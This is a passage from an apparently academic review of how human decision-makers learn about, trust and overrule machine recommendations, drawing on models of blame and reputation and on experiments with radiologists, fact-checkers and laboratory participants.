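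Boyacı and colleagues prove that the machine never lowers her overall accuracy. Their formulas also imply that the pair is never less accurate than the machine alone, because she examines the remaining patients only when that improves on the likelier answer. In the example, decisions based on the machine's findings alone would be right for at most 900 patients, so the pair's 950 is an instance of complementarity.

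She never overrules the machine when it clears a patient, but she declines to treat 167 of the 250 patients it doesn't clear, and 33 of those 167 are ill. If she had even less time, so that she would be right less than 60% of the time after a close look, she would send all 250 home without looking. An observer might mistake this for distrust, although she believes everything the machine reports. There would also be no complementarity, because she would make the same decisions without the machine.

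The result depends heavily on the assumption that the machine's findings are never false. A supervisor who also had to check for the machine's mistakes would have to divide the same limited attention among more tasks.

### Blame and reputation

The consequences of a wrong decision may depend on what the machine recommended. A doctor who wrongly sends home a patient the machine flagged may face a complaint or an audit that she would have escaped if the machine had agreed with her. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a decision-maker who knows how the machine's information relates to the outcome but incurs an extra penalty whenever she wrongly overrules its recommendation. They also derive this penalty from loss aversion, the psychological tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains relative to a reference point, which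 here is the recommended action.

The extra cost gives her two thresholds in place of one. Let u be the cost of an unnecessary biopsy and m the cost of a missed cancer, with Δu and Δm as the extra costs of making these errors against the machine's advice. She orders a biopsy when the risk exceeds

u / (u + m + Δm) for a flagged man,

(u + Δu) / (u + Δu + m) for an unflagged man.

If blame makes an error twice as bad for her when she has overruled the machine, her risk threshold for ordering a biopsy changes from 15% to 8% for flagged men and 26% for unflagged ones. An unflagged man in whom she feels a lump has a risk of 23%. That is above 15%, so she should order the biopsy, but it is below 26%, so she doesn't, and the pair does no better than the machine alone.

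In this model, the supervisor overrules too rarely. The two together can still do better than either alone, but only when her private information is strong enough to pass the shifted thresholds. If she is more accurate than the machine and the blame is heavy enough, she accepts machine errors that she would have avoided on her own.

Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* provides some evidence for this from a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright finds this consistent with recommendations changing the consequences a judge faces for a decision, for example by reducing the blame if a released defendant reoffends. That would help explain why recommendations affect decisions even though they may contain no new prediction.

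McLaughlin and Spiess propose that the machine less often give the recommendation the supervisor has more to lose by overruling, and that it return "don't know" in doubtful cases. That answer gives the supervisor less information but frees her to use her own.

McLaughlin and Spiess's later paper, *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (2024), treats overruling more generally. It splits the value of a set of recommendations into the result of following them all and the gain or loss when the person departs from them. In an online experiment, participants made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions with one of several recommendation algorithms. The best algorithm was designed on the assumption that people would follow it only when they were uncertain, and it aimed its advice at those cases. Participants who used it made better decisions than both unaided participants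 and any of the algorithms alone. This shows that whether a person and a machine do better together can depend on what the machine is built to recommend, although hypothetical hiring carries none of the blame that a judge or doctor faces.

Concern for one's reputation can also have the opposite effect, leading workers to overrule the algorithm when they shouldn't. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) assumes that skilled workers know better than the algorithm and unskilled ones don't, so only the skilled should overrule it. But if only they did, overruling it even once would prove a worker's skill, so unskilled workers would want to do it too.

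Suppose half the workers are right 90% of the time and half 60%, the algorithm is right 80% of the time, and all errors are independent. Skilled workers who trust themselves overrule the algorithm in 26% of cases. If the employer sees overrulings but no outcomes, and unskilled workers care almost only about their reputation, they will overrule about as often as skilled workers do. Their accuracy is then 68%, though they could reach 80% by always following the algorithm. Accuracy across all workers is 79%, compared with 75% for the workers alone and 80% for the algorithm alone. It would be 85% if every worker did what was best for the decision.

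These figures illustrate a simplified version of the argument. An employer who also saw outcomes would notice that unskilled workers were usually wrong when they overruled the machine, which would make imitation less attractive.

### Telling the explanations apart

The models differ on which recommendations a supervisor overrules and on what would make her stop. The table uses the biopsy figures where they exist.

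| Reason for overruling | Cases she overrules | Cancer rate among unflagged men she biopsies | Effect of seeing every outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt about the machine's accuracy | Those where her own opinion differs, while her confidence is low | 2% | She comes to follow the better machine |
| Private information | A few, with strong evidence missing from the records | 23% | She continues, rightly |
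| Correlation neglect | Those with striking evidence the machine has already used | 8% | She may learn to discount shared evidence |
| Limited attention | Flags she has no time to examine, or examines and rejects | No such biopsies | None, unless she gets more time |
| Fear of blame | Only those where her evidence is very strong | Above 26% | None, unless the blame changes |
| Reputation | Those where an employer can see her independence | Low if she is unskilled | Weaker motive if the employer sees outcomes too |

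Showing the supervisor every outcome separates doubt about the machine's accuracy from most of the other reasons for overruling it, but may not separate it from correlation neglect, since both could fade with feedback. An experimenter could tell these two apart by marking which evidence the machine had used. This should help a supervisor who counts evidence twice and make little difference to one who is unsure of the machine's accuracy.

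An experimenter could test for blame by showing supervisors the same risk estimate with and without an explicit recommendation. A supervisor who cares only about the information should decide the same way in both cases. Hiding overrulings from the employer should reduce those meant to impress, and extra time should matter most to a supervisor who is short of attention.

Private information is the hardest to identify, because researchers who have only the machine's records cannot see it. They can check whether overruled cases turn out as the supervisor expected. If she orders biopsies when the risk is 15% or more, at least 15% of the unflagged men she biopsies should have cancer. But she can pass this test on average and still make many mistakes. Suppose she biopsies equal numbers of men with lumps, who have a 23% risk, and men whose blood test she counted twice, who have an 8% risk. Just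 over 15% of them have cancer, but half of her overrulings are wrong because the second group's risk is below her threshold.

This check also works only when the supervisor overrules the machine by acting. The hurried doctor overrules only by sending flagged men home, so researchers cannot apply the check to her unless they follow those men up. The same is true of the hesitant doctor, who waits until she and the machine agree.

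## Laboratory experiments on how people learn about a machine

Experimenters know the correct answer in every case, so they can test whether people who see every outcome learn to follow a more accurate machine. Most experiments that track people's opinion of a machine from case to case reveal every outcome. These experiments therefore provide much evidence about how people learn from outcomes, but little about what people do when they don't see them.

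### Confidence lost after seeing a machine err

In the study that gave algorithm aversion its name, Dietvorst and colleagues had 361 people in a university laboratory play admissions officers and predict how well business students had done, as a percentile among their classmates. First, one group made forecasts for 15 students, another saw a statistical model's forecasts for 15 students, a third did both, and a fourth skipped this stage. The first three groups saw the student's true percentile after each forecast. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students, at a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

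Participants would have earned an average of $1.78 from the model's forecasts and $1.38 from their own. Yet those who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it than those who had not. The same happened when participants ranked American states by number of airline passengers, a task in which people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. Even they chose it less often than participants who had never seen its forecasts, though the difference was not statistically significant in one of the four studies that allow this comparison.

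Missing outcomes cannot have caused this, and part of it was sensible learning. In the first study, participants who had seen no forecasts guessed that 47% of the model's forecasts would fall within five percentiles of the truth, when the true share was about 18%. Those who had watched only the model make forecasts guessed 28%, so their opinion of the model was lower but more accurate.

Their choices are harder to defend. Participants who had seen both sets of forecasts still thought the model slightly better on average, guessing 37% for the model and 32% for themselves. Yet across the studies, people who had seen the model make forecasts usually chose the human, as did most of those who said they were equally confident in both. In a large airline study, among participants who thought the model more likely than themselves to predict a rank perfectly, 63% chose the model if they had not seen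 it make forecasts and 55% if they had. This behaviour resembles that of the supervisor in de Véricourt and Gurkan's Theorem 5, who relies on her own judgement more than her belief about the machine justifies.

Each participant chose only once, after at most 10 or 15 forecasts, so the studies don't show whether more experience would have made people more willing to use the machine.

### Opinions that move slowly or not at all

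In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 American adults ten grammar questions, ten travel-planning problems and ten questions about pictures, in random order. The researchers had scripted an AI to be right 30%, 60% and 90% of the time on these tasks. Participants either answered each question themselves or let the AI answer it. In both cases they then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

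To compare these estimates with Bayes' rule, the researchers had to measure how firmly each participant held her first opinion, so they asked her in advance how one right or one wrong answer would change it. Suppose she starts at 70%, and her replies imply that she holds this opinion as firmly as if she had already seen ten answers, seven of them right. A right answer should then raise her estimate to 8 out of 11, or 73%, and a wrong one should lower it to 7 out of 11, or 64%. Participants changed their estimates in the right direction, but on average by only about half as much (0.52 times) as Bayes' rule requires.

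Participants also carried opinions from one task to the next. An estimate ten points higher at the end of one task was associated with a starting estimate about three points higher in the next. Biswas and colleagues count this as an error because the tasks were unrelated. But someone who thinks a system good at one thing is probably good at others would do the same, and that belief may be reasonable outside this experiment.

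Slow learning alone would not change de Véricourt and Gurkan's main result. If a supervisor gave every outcome half its proper weight in log-odds, her log-odds would drift half as fast but in the same direction, so she would hesitate forever over the same machines. In the region where she requires both signals to agree, her log-odds would take about 280 cases to rise by one, instead of 140.

The average may also misdescribe what individuals did. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed the same data and found that 67.3% of the estimates did not change from one answer to the next. Among those that did, the average change was 95% of the Bayesian one. The 95% figure overstates how well participants updated, because it excludes every occasion on which they should have changed their estimate and didn't. Some unchanged estimates may also hide small changes of opinion,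 since someone who answers in multiples of ten may not report a shift of three points.

Some participants, however, do seem to have learned nothing. Those who never changed an estimate in all 30 trials stayed an average of 29.5 points away from the AI's true accuracy, while the others began a task 30.5 points away on average and ended it 21.1 points away. The two groups saw equally surprising results, so the first had as much reason to change their estimates. When the researchers fitted 13 models of learning to each person's ten estimates on a task, "no change" fitted best in about a third of cases. For 42 of the 240 people, it fitted best on all three tasks. But ten estimates are few for this purpose, and in simulations the procedure identified only 60% of the people who never changed.

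A supervisor like that sticks to the rule her first impression implied, without hesitating or learning. If she starts with a low opinion of a more accurate machine, she overrules it forever, even though she sees every outcome. Her decisions would look different from those of the endlessly hesitating supervisor, who keeps changing her mind.

Participants changed their estimates about as often after answering a question themselves (33% of the time) as after letting the AI answer (30%). As the basic model assumes, people seem to learn from watching a machine even when they are not following it, provided that they see whether it was right.

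### Learning what a machine's confidence is worth

Many machines attach a confidence score to each recommendation, and the score may be too high or too low. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust: How Humans Mentally Recalibrate AI Confidence Signals*, tested whether people can learn to correct for this. In each of 50 trials, their 200 participants watched moving coloured dots for one second. An AI then named the more common colour and gave its confidence, and participants judged whether it was right and immediately learned the answer. The colours were actually always equally common and the AI was "right" half the time at random, so only its confidence could help participants judge.

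Participants were in one of four groups, which differed in how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy. The table gives the share of their judgements that were correct.

| AI's stated confidence | First ten trials | Last ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (surer when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

A perfect observer would have scored 97%. People who see every outcome can evidently learn a lot about a machine within 50 cases, even when its reported reliability is misleading.

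Learning was less successful in the reversed group. In the last 20 trials, 44% of this group were still right no more than 60% of the time, compared with under 15% of each of the other groups. Like everyone else, these participants began by assuming that a more confident AI was more likely to be right. By the end, according to the model Li and Steyvers fitted, they treated its confidence as almost meaningless. They had dropped their initial belief but had not learned that the reverse was true, which suggests that they considered that possibility very unlikely at the start.

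Participants in this experiment had no opinions of their own to defend, because the dots gave them no basis for forming any. That may be why they learned so well, while participants in the forecasting studies, who had to give up their own forecasts to trust the model, chose so badly. The tasks differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show whether this explanation is right.

### From trust to overruling

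A supervisor's opinion of the machine matters only if it changes her decisions. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tracked people's trust in an AI and their decisions over 30 problems in a row. For each problem, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and made a final decision. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. In the first experiment, two groups of 30 laypeople answered science questions, and a group of 20 doctors made diagnoses from written symptoms.

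When their first answer differed from the AI's, participants were more likely to switch to the AI's answer if they had just reported high trust. The correlation between trust and switching was between 0.80 and 0.95 in the three groups. These figures exaggerate how predictable any one person is, because Srinivasan and Thomason averaged all the decisions made at each level of trust before calculating the correlations. The figures also combine lasting differences between trusting and distrustful people with changes in one person's trust over time, and only the changes are relevant to learning.

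Low trust led the doctors to reject 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. High trust led them to accept 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when they trusted it less. The AI was right 71% of the time and the doctors alone were right 74% of the time, so doctors who often overruled it were not overlooking a better machine. They did fail to use its confidence score, which was accurate and which they could have used to decide when to defer to the AI.

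Biswas and colleagues separated participants' beliefs about the AI from their confidence in themselves. A ten-point rise in a participant's estimate of the AI's accuracy raised the odds that she would let it answer by about 21%, while the same rise in confidence in her own ability lowered them by about 14%. This fits the learning models, in which the supervisor compares the machine with herself. She can therefore keep overruling a machine even after coming to think it more accurate, if her confidence in herself has also risen.

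Srinivasan and Thomason gave participants a short explanation supporting the AI's answer whenever they rated their trust below 5. In those cases, wrongful rejections fell by 13–31% and the accuracy of final decisions rose by 10–19%. Showing an explanation every time worked less well, and it made the doctors' decisions worse. A hospital could not easily copy the selective method, because it requires asking people after every case how much they trust the machine. The researchers could not reliably tell from participants' behaviour alone whether trust was low or high.

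### Whether errors count for more than successes

In de Véricourt and Gurkan's Theorem 6, a supervisor who gives a machine's errors too much weight can end up permanently rejecting a better machine. To test for this bias, experimenters need to know how much weight an error deserves, which is often more than a success deserves. Suppose someone believes a machine is right 90% of the time, as firmly as if she had seen ten answers. By Bayes' rule, a right answer should raise her estimate by about 0.9 percentage points, and a wrong one should lower it by about 8.2. She gives errors too much weight only if the difference between her reactions is larger than that.

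Dietvorst and colleagues offer mixed evidence by this standard. Seeing the model's forecasts lowered confidence in the model in all four studies that tested it, while seeing the human's forecasts lowered confidence in the human in only one, although the human's mistakes were larger. But participants had also expected far more of the model. In the larger airline study, those who had seen no forecasts thought the model would rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and that they themselves would manage 17, when the true figures were 6 and 2. Because the model fell further short of expectations, an unbiased person would also have lost more confidence in it.

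A different measure from the same study does look like bias. Before seeing any forecasts, participants guessed that the model would be wrong by 5.1 ranks on average; the true figure was about 4.4. Those who had seen both sets of forecasts guessed 6.5, so experience had made their estimate of the model's error less accurate. They estimated their own average error at 8.3 ranks, which was almost exactly right.

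Li and Steyvers measured the weights directly. In their model, a participant's general trust in the AI changes after each trial by her surprise times a learning rate, which may differ after right and wrong answers.

| AI's stated confidence | Learning rate after a right answer | Learning rate after a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Too high | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Too low | 0.51 | 0.14 |

Participants learned faster from the AI's errors than from its successes when it was overconfident, and more than three times as fast from its successes as from its errors when it was underconfident. The two rates were closer together in the remaining two groups. Li and Steyvers conclude that people attend most to whatever reveals how the AI's confidence is wrong.

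Suppose a participant at the start of the experiment faces an overconfident AI that reports 90% confidence. With typical starting values, the model implies that she gives it about an 86% chance of being right. If it is wrong, her surprise is 0.86 and her trust falls by 0.40 on the log-odds scale. If it is right, her surprise is 0.14 and her trust rises by only 0.04. The error changes her trust ten times as much as the success. The difference in surprise accounts for a factor of six, and the unequal learning rates account for the remaining factor of 1.6.

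Theorem 6 therefore poorly describes these participants, since it assumes a supervisor who always overcounts a machine's errors. We cannot tell from the learning rates whether any participant comes near the factor of 3.24 at which the doctor in the biopsy example rejects the better machine for good, because that factor multiplies the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, whereas the learning rates multiply surprise.

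The reanalysis by Biswas and colleagues found a weaker sign that people respond differently to an AI's right and wrong answers. After equally surprising results, the odds that a participant changed her estimate were about 12% lower when the AI had been right than when it had been wrong. A learning model with separate rates for good and bad news fit about a quarter of the tracks best, but in simulations the procedure for choosing the best model correctly identified such learners only 40% of the time.

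Their data also suggest how errors could have too much influence on people's opinions of a machine, even if people don't dislike machines. Participants were much more likely to change an estimate after a big surprise than after a small one. If the person in the earlier example is correct that the machine is right 90% of the time, nine right answers and one wrong one should leave her opinion about where it was, because the nine small rises cancel the one large fall. But if she ignores changes of about a point, only the fall counts, and her opinion drops even though the machine is as good as she thought. Biswas and colleagues cannot tell whether participants ignored the small changes or just left them out of their answers. An experimenter could find out by checking whether people also become less willing to use the machine over a long run of good performance with occasional errors.

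### Cases whose outcome nobody sees

The endless hesitation also depends on the supervisor giving almost no weight to the cases in which she doesn't act.

Psychologists have studied a similar situation without machines, in which people learn a task but see only some of the outcomes. Elwin, Juslin and colleagues (2007), in *Constructivist Coding*, found that the missing outcomes did not impair performance. Participants reconstructed their experience from their general knowledge of the task, rather than simply storing the outcomes they saw. *What is coded into memory in the absence of outcome feedback?* reports three further experiments, in some of which the participants' own decisions determined which outcomes they saw. The results supported the idea that people fill in a missing outcome with the one they think most likely, and remember the case accordingly.

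A doctor who did this would eventually stop hesitating. Every man she sends home has a risk of cancer below 15%, so she would remember all of them as healthy. While she follows the better machine, she would count the 86 unflagged men in every hundred as 86 correct recommendations. Each adds 0.305 to her log-odds that the machine is the better type, an average of +0.26 per case over all hundred men. That is slightly more than she should infer from unchecked men, and it easily outweighs the −0.05 from the men she biopsies.

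At lower levels of belief, she also sends home some men whom the machine flagged. She would remember them all as false alarms, although about a third of them have cancer. The evidence from the unflagged men would still outweigh this, and her log-odds would rise by about 0.17 per case while she required both signals and 0.16 while she followed only her own. She would learn that she had the better machine, partly from outcomes she had assumed and not observed.

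Filling in outcomes might harm the lender with the worse machine. If she were more than 97% sure that the machine was the better type, she would assume that everybody it rejected would have defaulted, so each rejection would strengthen her mistaken belief. Filling in outcomes helps the doctor because her guesses about the men she sends home are mostly right, whereas this lender's guesses about the people rejected are mostly wrong.

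These calculations go some way beyond the experiments, whose participants learned about a task rather than an adviser. To learn about a machine, the doctor would have to remember the outcome she had imagined and also match it with what the machine had recommended, and she may do only the first. The experiment described earlier suggests this, because its participants adjusted to an AI assistant's quality only after learning the right answers.

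According to Biswas and colleagues' summary, Lu and Yin found in 2021 that people who get little feedback judge a machine by rules of thumb, which can make them rely on it too much or too little. An obvious candidate for such a rule is how often the machine agrees with them. In the biopsy example, the doctor and the better machine agree on 77% of the men. If she counts every disagreement as the machine's mistake, a machine that makes exactly the same mistakes as she does will seem perfect, and the better machine, which is right 95% of the time, will seem to be right only 77% of the time, slightly less often than she is.

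No published experiment appears to test the theory directly. Such a test would show participants a machine's recommendation in every case but the truth only when they acted. The closest is the moving-dots experiment by Kumar and colleagues, but participants who stopped asking for advice also stopped seeing the recommendations, whereas the doctor always sees them. Researchers seldom vary feedback of any kind. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites a survey of 124 studies of decisions made with AI, only six of which told participants the outcomes.

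### What fifty trials can show about endless hesitation

Even an experiment that hid the right outcomes could not show that a particular person will hesitate forever. In the region where the doctor requires both signals to agree, her log-odds rise by about 0.35 on average over 50 cases, while luck typically moves them by about 1.3 in either direction. Over those 50 cases, a doctor who will always hesitate therefore looks the same as one who is slowly learning to trust the machine.

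An experimenter could test the drift instead. She would choose a task in which acting is seldom right, give participants an accurate machine that flags few cases, and reveal the truth only when they act. Some participants would start with high trust in the machine and others with low trust. According to the theory, high trust should fall and low trust should rise. In a comparison group that saw every outcome, trust should end up high wherever it began. With 200 participants, chance would move the group's average by only about 0.1, so 50 cases might be enough.

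Low stakes would still be a problem. The doctor in the model never orders a biopsy just to learn about the machine. Li and Steyvers paid participants one cent for each correct answer, and Srinivasan and Thomason paid ten cents, so participants could test the machine out of curiosity and lose little if they were wrong. Enough curiosity would end the hesitation. Participants also don't risk losing patients or facing complaints, so such an experiment could easily make people look quicker to trust a machine than they are at work.

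Trials with professionals have higher stakes, but most do not account for learning. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them in medicine. Only 51 accounted for the possibility that people's behaviour changes as they use the algorithm. In one common design, each doctor sees the machine's advice for a random subset of her cases. What she learns from those cases then affects how she decides the others, so comparing the two sets of cases gives a biased estimate of the machine's effect on her decisions.

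Wang and Baiocchi propose giving some doctors the machine from the start, others only later and others not at all, and taking it away again from some. Researchers could then measure the effect of experience by comparing doctors who have used the machine for months with doctors who are seeing it for the first time. To learn whether experience had made the doctors' overrulings better or worse, the researchers would still have to follow up the patients on whom nobody acted.

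## Experiments on how people weigh a machine's advice against their own judgement

A supervisor has to combine the machine's recommendation with her own judgement in every case, and she can do this badly even if she knows exactly how accurate the machine is. To measure such errors, researchers compare people's conclusions with those a perfect Bayesian reasoner would draw from the same evidence.

### Radiologists who gained nothing from a better machine

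Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients at Stanford's hospitals (*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, 2023, revised November 2025). For each possible abnormality, the radiologists estimated the probability that it was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

All the radiologists saw the X-ray. In a two-by-two design, the researchers varied whether they also saw an AI's probabilities and whether they saw the clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results). The AI had been trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays and used only the image, so the history gave radiologists information the AI lacked. Most participants assessed different patients in each of the four conditions. Another 68 assessed the same patients with and without the AI, so the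 researchers could see how its estimate changed each radiologist's opinion of a given patient.

Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers had five experienced chest specialists assess every case and counted an abnormality as present if the specialists' average probability was above 50%. This standard may sometimes be wrong, but the main results held under several other definitions.

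The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical rule that best combined its estimates with a typical radiologist's would have been more accurate than 86% of them. Yet radiologists were no more accurate on average when they saw the AI's estimates, so there was no augmentation. They did take the AI into account, because the average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%. By contrast, seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%.

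In the average, gains in some cases cancel out losses in others. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI put the probability of an abnormality close to zero, and less accurate when it gave a middling probability. They also became less accurate with the AI's help when they had been confident that nothing was wrong. Some of this last effect could be chance, because an extreme first reading tends to be followed by a less extreme one. That problem doesn't arise when cases are grouped by the AI's estimate.

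### Why extra information can do harm

A perfect reasoner never expects to do worse with more information, so the radiologists must have been combining the evidence wrongly. Agarwal and colleagues describe how they did so with the equation

log-odds with the AI = b × evidence from the AI + d × log-odds without the AI.

A perfect reasoner sets both b and d to 1 and counts only the evidence from the AI that adds to her own. If b is smaller than d, she gives the AI too little weight relative to herself, which the researchers call automation neglect. She may also ignore the overlap between her estimate and the AI's, which both rest on the same X-ray. This is a broad form of correlation neglect.

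To tell the two errors apart, the researchers used data from the radiologists who had read the same patients' cases twice. They calculated the AI's evidence in two ways, one allowing for what the radiologist had already concluded and the other treating the two opinions as independent, and checked which better predicted her estimate after she saw the AI's. The version that assumed independence fitted far better, with b at 0.26 and d at 0.87. The radiologists thus counted shared evidence twice, and they gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it would have deserved if it had been independent.

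An example shows why double counting is the more dangerous error. Suppose 10% of patients have an abnormality. A radiologist puts one patient's risk at 30%, and the AI puts it at 25%, largely because of the same shadow on the X-ray. Of patients with this pair of estimates, 27% have the abnormality, so she should lower her estimate slightly. But if she treats the AI's figure as independent evidence, she compares it with the base rate of 10% and concludes that it triples the odds. Even if she gives this evidence a weight of only 0.26, and her own opinion full weight, her estimate rises to 36%.

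Judging by their decisions, the radiologists typically considered a missed abnormality twice as bad as a false alarm, so a follow-up was worth recommending when the probability of an abnormality was above 33%. The AI's lower estimate would therefore lead the radiologist to recommend a follow-up when she had correctly decided against one on her own.

If she only gave the AI too little weight, she would move from 30% towards 27% and stop too soon. Whenever that smaller step changed her decision, the full step would have changed it too. The researchers prove that a person who makes only this error can never do worse with the AI's help than without it, provided she gives her own opinion exactly its proper weight. The radiologists' weight on their own opinion, 0.87, is close to the proper weight. Giving the AI too much weight can also do harm, but these radiologists gave it too little. Amin and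 colleagues also conclude, from their theory of correlation neglect, that help can make decisions worse.

When the AI put the probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their estimates on average, although a perfect reasoner would have lowered them. The table groups their readings by how the AI's estimate should have changed theirs, compared with how it would have changed the estimate of someone who treated the AI's as independent of their own. The average error was 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1.

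| Correct change of opinion | Share of readings | Effect of the AI on error |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction, at least as large | 25% | −0.111 |
| Same direction, but smaller | 54% | +0.033 |
| Opposite direction | 22% | +0.043 |

The three effects cancel almost exactly when weighted by the size of each group, so a machine better than most of the radiologists could influence them without making them more accurate on average.

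### Dividing the cases

Since assistance did harm in some cases, Agarwal and colleagues looked for the best way to divide the work. Their procedure used the AI's estimate to assign each case to the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist with the AI's help. It minimised the cost of errors plus about $10 for each reading by a radiologist.

For airspace opacity, one of the two main abnormalities, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If a missed diagnosis is very costly, radiologists should take part in about half the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's estimate, though they would never need to work without it if they reasoned perfectly. In the cases where the AI's help improved their readings most, its estimate alone was even better, and its help saved them no time.

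The best division of cases leads to fewer serious errors than either the radiologists or the AI alone. A hospital could therefore achieve complementarity by having the radiologists and the AI work separately, even though showing radiologists the AI's estimates doesn't achieve it. This conclusion depends on the radiologists' errors staying as they are. If they learned to combine the evidence correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist with the AI's help.

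### Fact-checkers who overrated their own evidence

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, ran a similar experiment in which ordinary Americans judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. The figures here come from the August 2026 version. The AI was GPT-4o, a leading language model in mid-2024, without internet access. The researchers adjusted its probability estimates so that, for example, 80% of the statements it rated 80% likely to be true were true, and they checked that participants understood this. Participants could search the web, earned 35 cents for each right answer and learned after each statement whether it was true.

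In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements and could see the AI's probability for each one. They were right more often than the AI when its probability was near 50%, but when it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow the AI. The researchers then tested several ways of dividing the work between people and the AI, using 2,000 new participants.

| Who decides | Right decisions |
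|---|---|
| People without the AI | 68.9% |
| The AI | 73.3% |
| People who see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| The AI where it is confident, people without its probability elsewhere | 74.7% |
| The AI where it is confident, people who see its probability elsewhere | 74.9% |

When people saw the AI's probability for every statement, they did better than people alone but not better than the AI alone. Dividing the statements between people and the AI gave better results than either achieved alone, and showing people the AI's probability for the statements they decided made almost no difference.

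Unlike in the radiology experiment, participants' own evidence overlapped little with the AI's, so treating the two as independent was nearly correct. To find out what had gone wrong instead, the researchers used the answers people gave without the AI to estimate how good their own evidence was. They then compared how strongly people responded to that evidence, and to the AI's probability, with how strongly they should have. This method assumes that everyone combines evidence by the same rule.

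People gave the AI's advice about the right weight but gave their own evidence far too much. For example, 29% of the statements they had called definitely false were true. The researchers estimated that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, correcting neglect of the AI would raise it by 0.1, and perfect reasoning would raise it by 2.2. Participants also made less effort when the AI was confident. They spent about 40% less time on a statement the AI was sure was true than on one it rated at 50%, but this reduced the quality of their own evidence only slightly.

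Using the equation applied to the radiologists, the researchers estimated weights of 0.8 for the AI's evidence and 1.6 for the fact-checkers' own, compared with 0.26 and 0.87 for the radiologists. These different weights can lead to the same decision. Suppose that half of all statements are true, a person's own evidence makes one 70% likely to be true, and the AI's independent evidence makes it 20% likely. Combined correctly, the evidence makes the statement 37% likely to be true. Someone using the radiologists' weights would arrive at 59%, and someone using the fact-checkers' weights at 56%, so both would wrongly overrule the AI.

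The researchers suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it. Moehring similarly told Krass (2025), in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, that radiologists make these judgements so often that they learn how reliable their own evidence is. The radiology experiment measured the weight radiologists gave their own judgement against their unaided estimates, so it could have missed overconfidence in those estimates. But the results held when the researchers first corrected the estimates for overconfidence. The explanation is still a guess, because the two experiments differ in task, payment and feedback as well as expertise.

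Overruling a machine does more harm when the machine is more accurate. Agarwal and colleagues also estimated the results of using GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, which classified 86.4% of statements correctly with web access. They predict that people who saw its probability for every statement would be right only 83.0% of the time. The best division of statements between people and the AI would still give people 14% of them, but this would improve on the AI alone by only 0.4 percentage points. These predictions assume that people respond to a given probability in the same way whichever model produced it.

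### A supervisor who is wrong about herself

De Véricourt and Gurkan's supervisor knows exactly how accurate she is and is uncertain only about the machine. The fact-checkers were told how reliable the AI's probabilities were and still gave their own evidence too much weight. De Véricourt and Gurkan count this as mistrust, but the fact-checkers did it with almost no mistrust of the AI.

Overconfidence changes the doctor's decisions in the biopsy example. Her sensitivity and specificity are both 80%, but suppose she believes they are 95%, the same as the better machine's. When she and that machine disagree, she thinks their opinions cancel out, so she puts the man's risk at the base rate of 10%. This is below her threshold of 15%, so she sends him home. Even if she is certain she has the better machine, she orders a biopsy only when both signals are positive.

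The basic model's drift formulas imply that she will become certain. Her log-odds rise when she has a low opinion of the better machine and follows her own judgement. They rise more slowly when she has a high opinion of it and waits for both signals to agree. She never follows the machine when it flags a man she isn't worried about, so she doesn't see the false alarms that would make her doubt it again.

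Overconfidence therefore stops her hesitating, but she still overrules the machine. The pair's loss stays at 0.145 per case, about twice the machine's 0.073. She already has the right opinion of the machine, so more evidence about it cannot help her. She needs evidence about her own judgement, such as a record of the men she sent home who later proved to have cancer.

### Giving advice the same weight in every case

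How much a supervisor should rely on her own judgement also depends on whether she has private information about the case. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) asked online participants to predict demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm's predictions. Participants tended to average their own prediction and the algorithm's, using the same weights whether or not they had useful private information. The researchers call this naïve advice-weighting, and found that it increased prediction error by 20–61%.

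Suppose an algorithm predicts sales of 100 units for each of two products. A manager knows that a local festival, which is not in the algorithm's data, will add 30 units to sales of the first, so she correctly predicts 130. She knows nothing extra about the second product, but instinctively predicts 80. If she always gives her own prediction a weight of 40%, her final forecasts are 112 and 92. She has relied too much on the algorithm for the first product, since she knew about the festival, and too little for the second, since she had no extra information.

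No single weight solves this problem, because a higher weight would bring the first prediction closer to 130 but move the second further from 100. Donahue and colleagues proved that, in their model, a person who gives the machine the same weight in every case cannot achieve complementarity.

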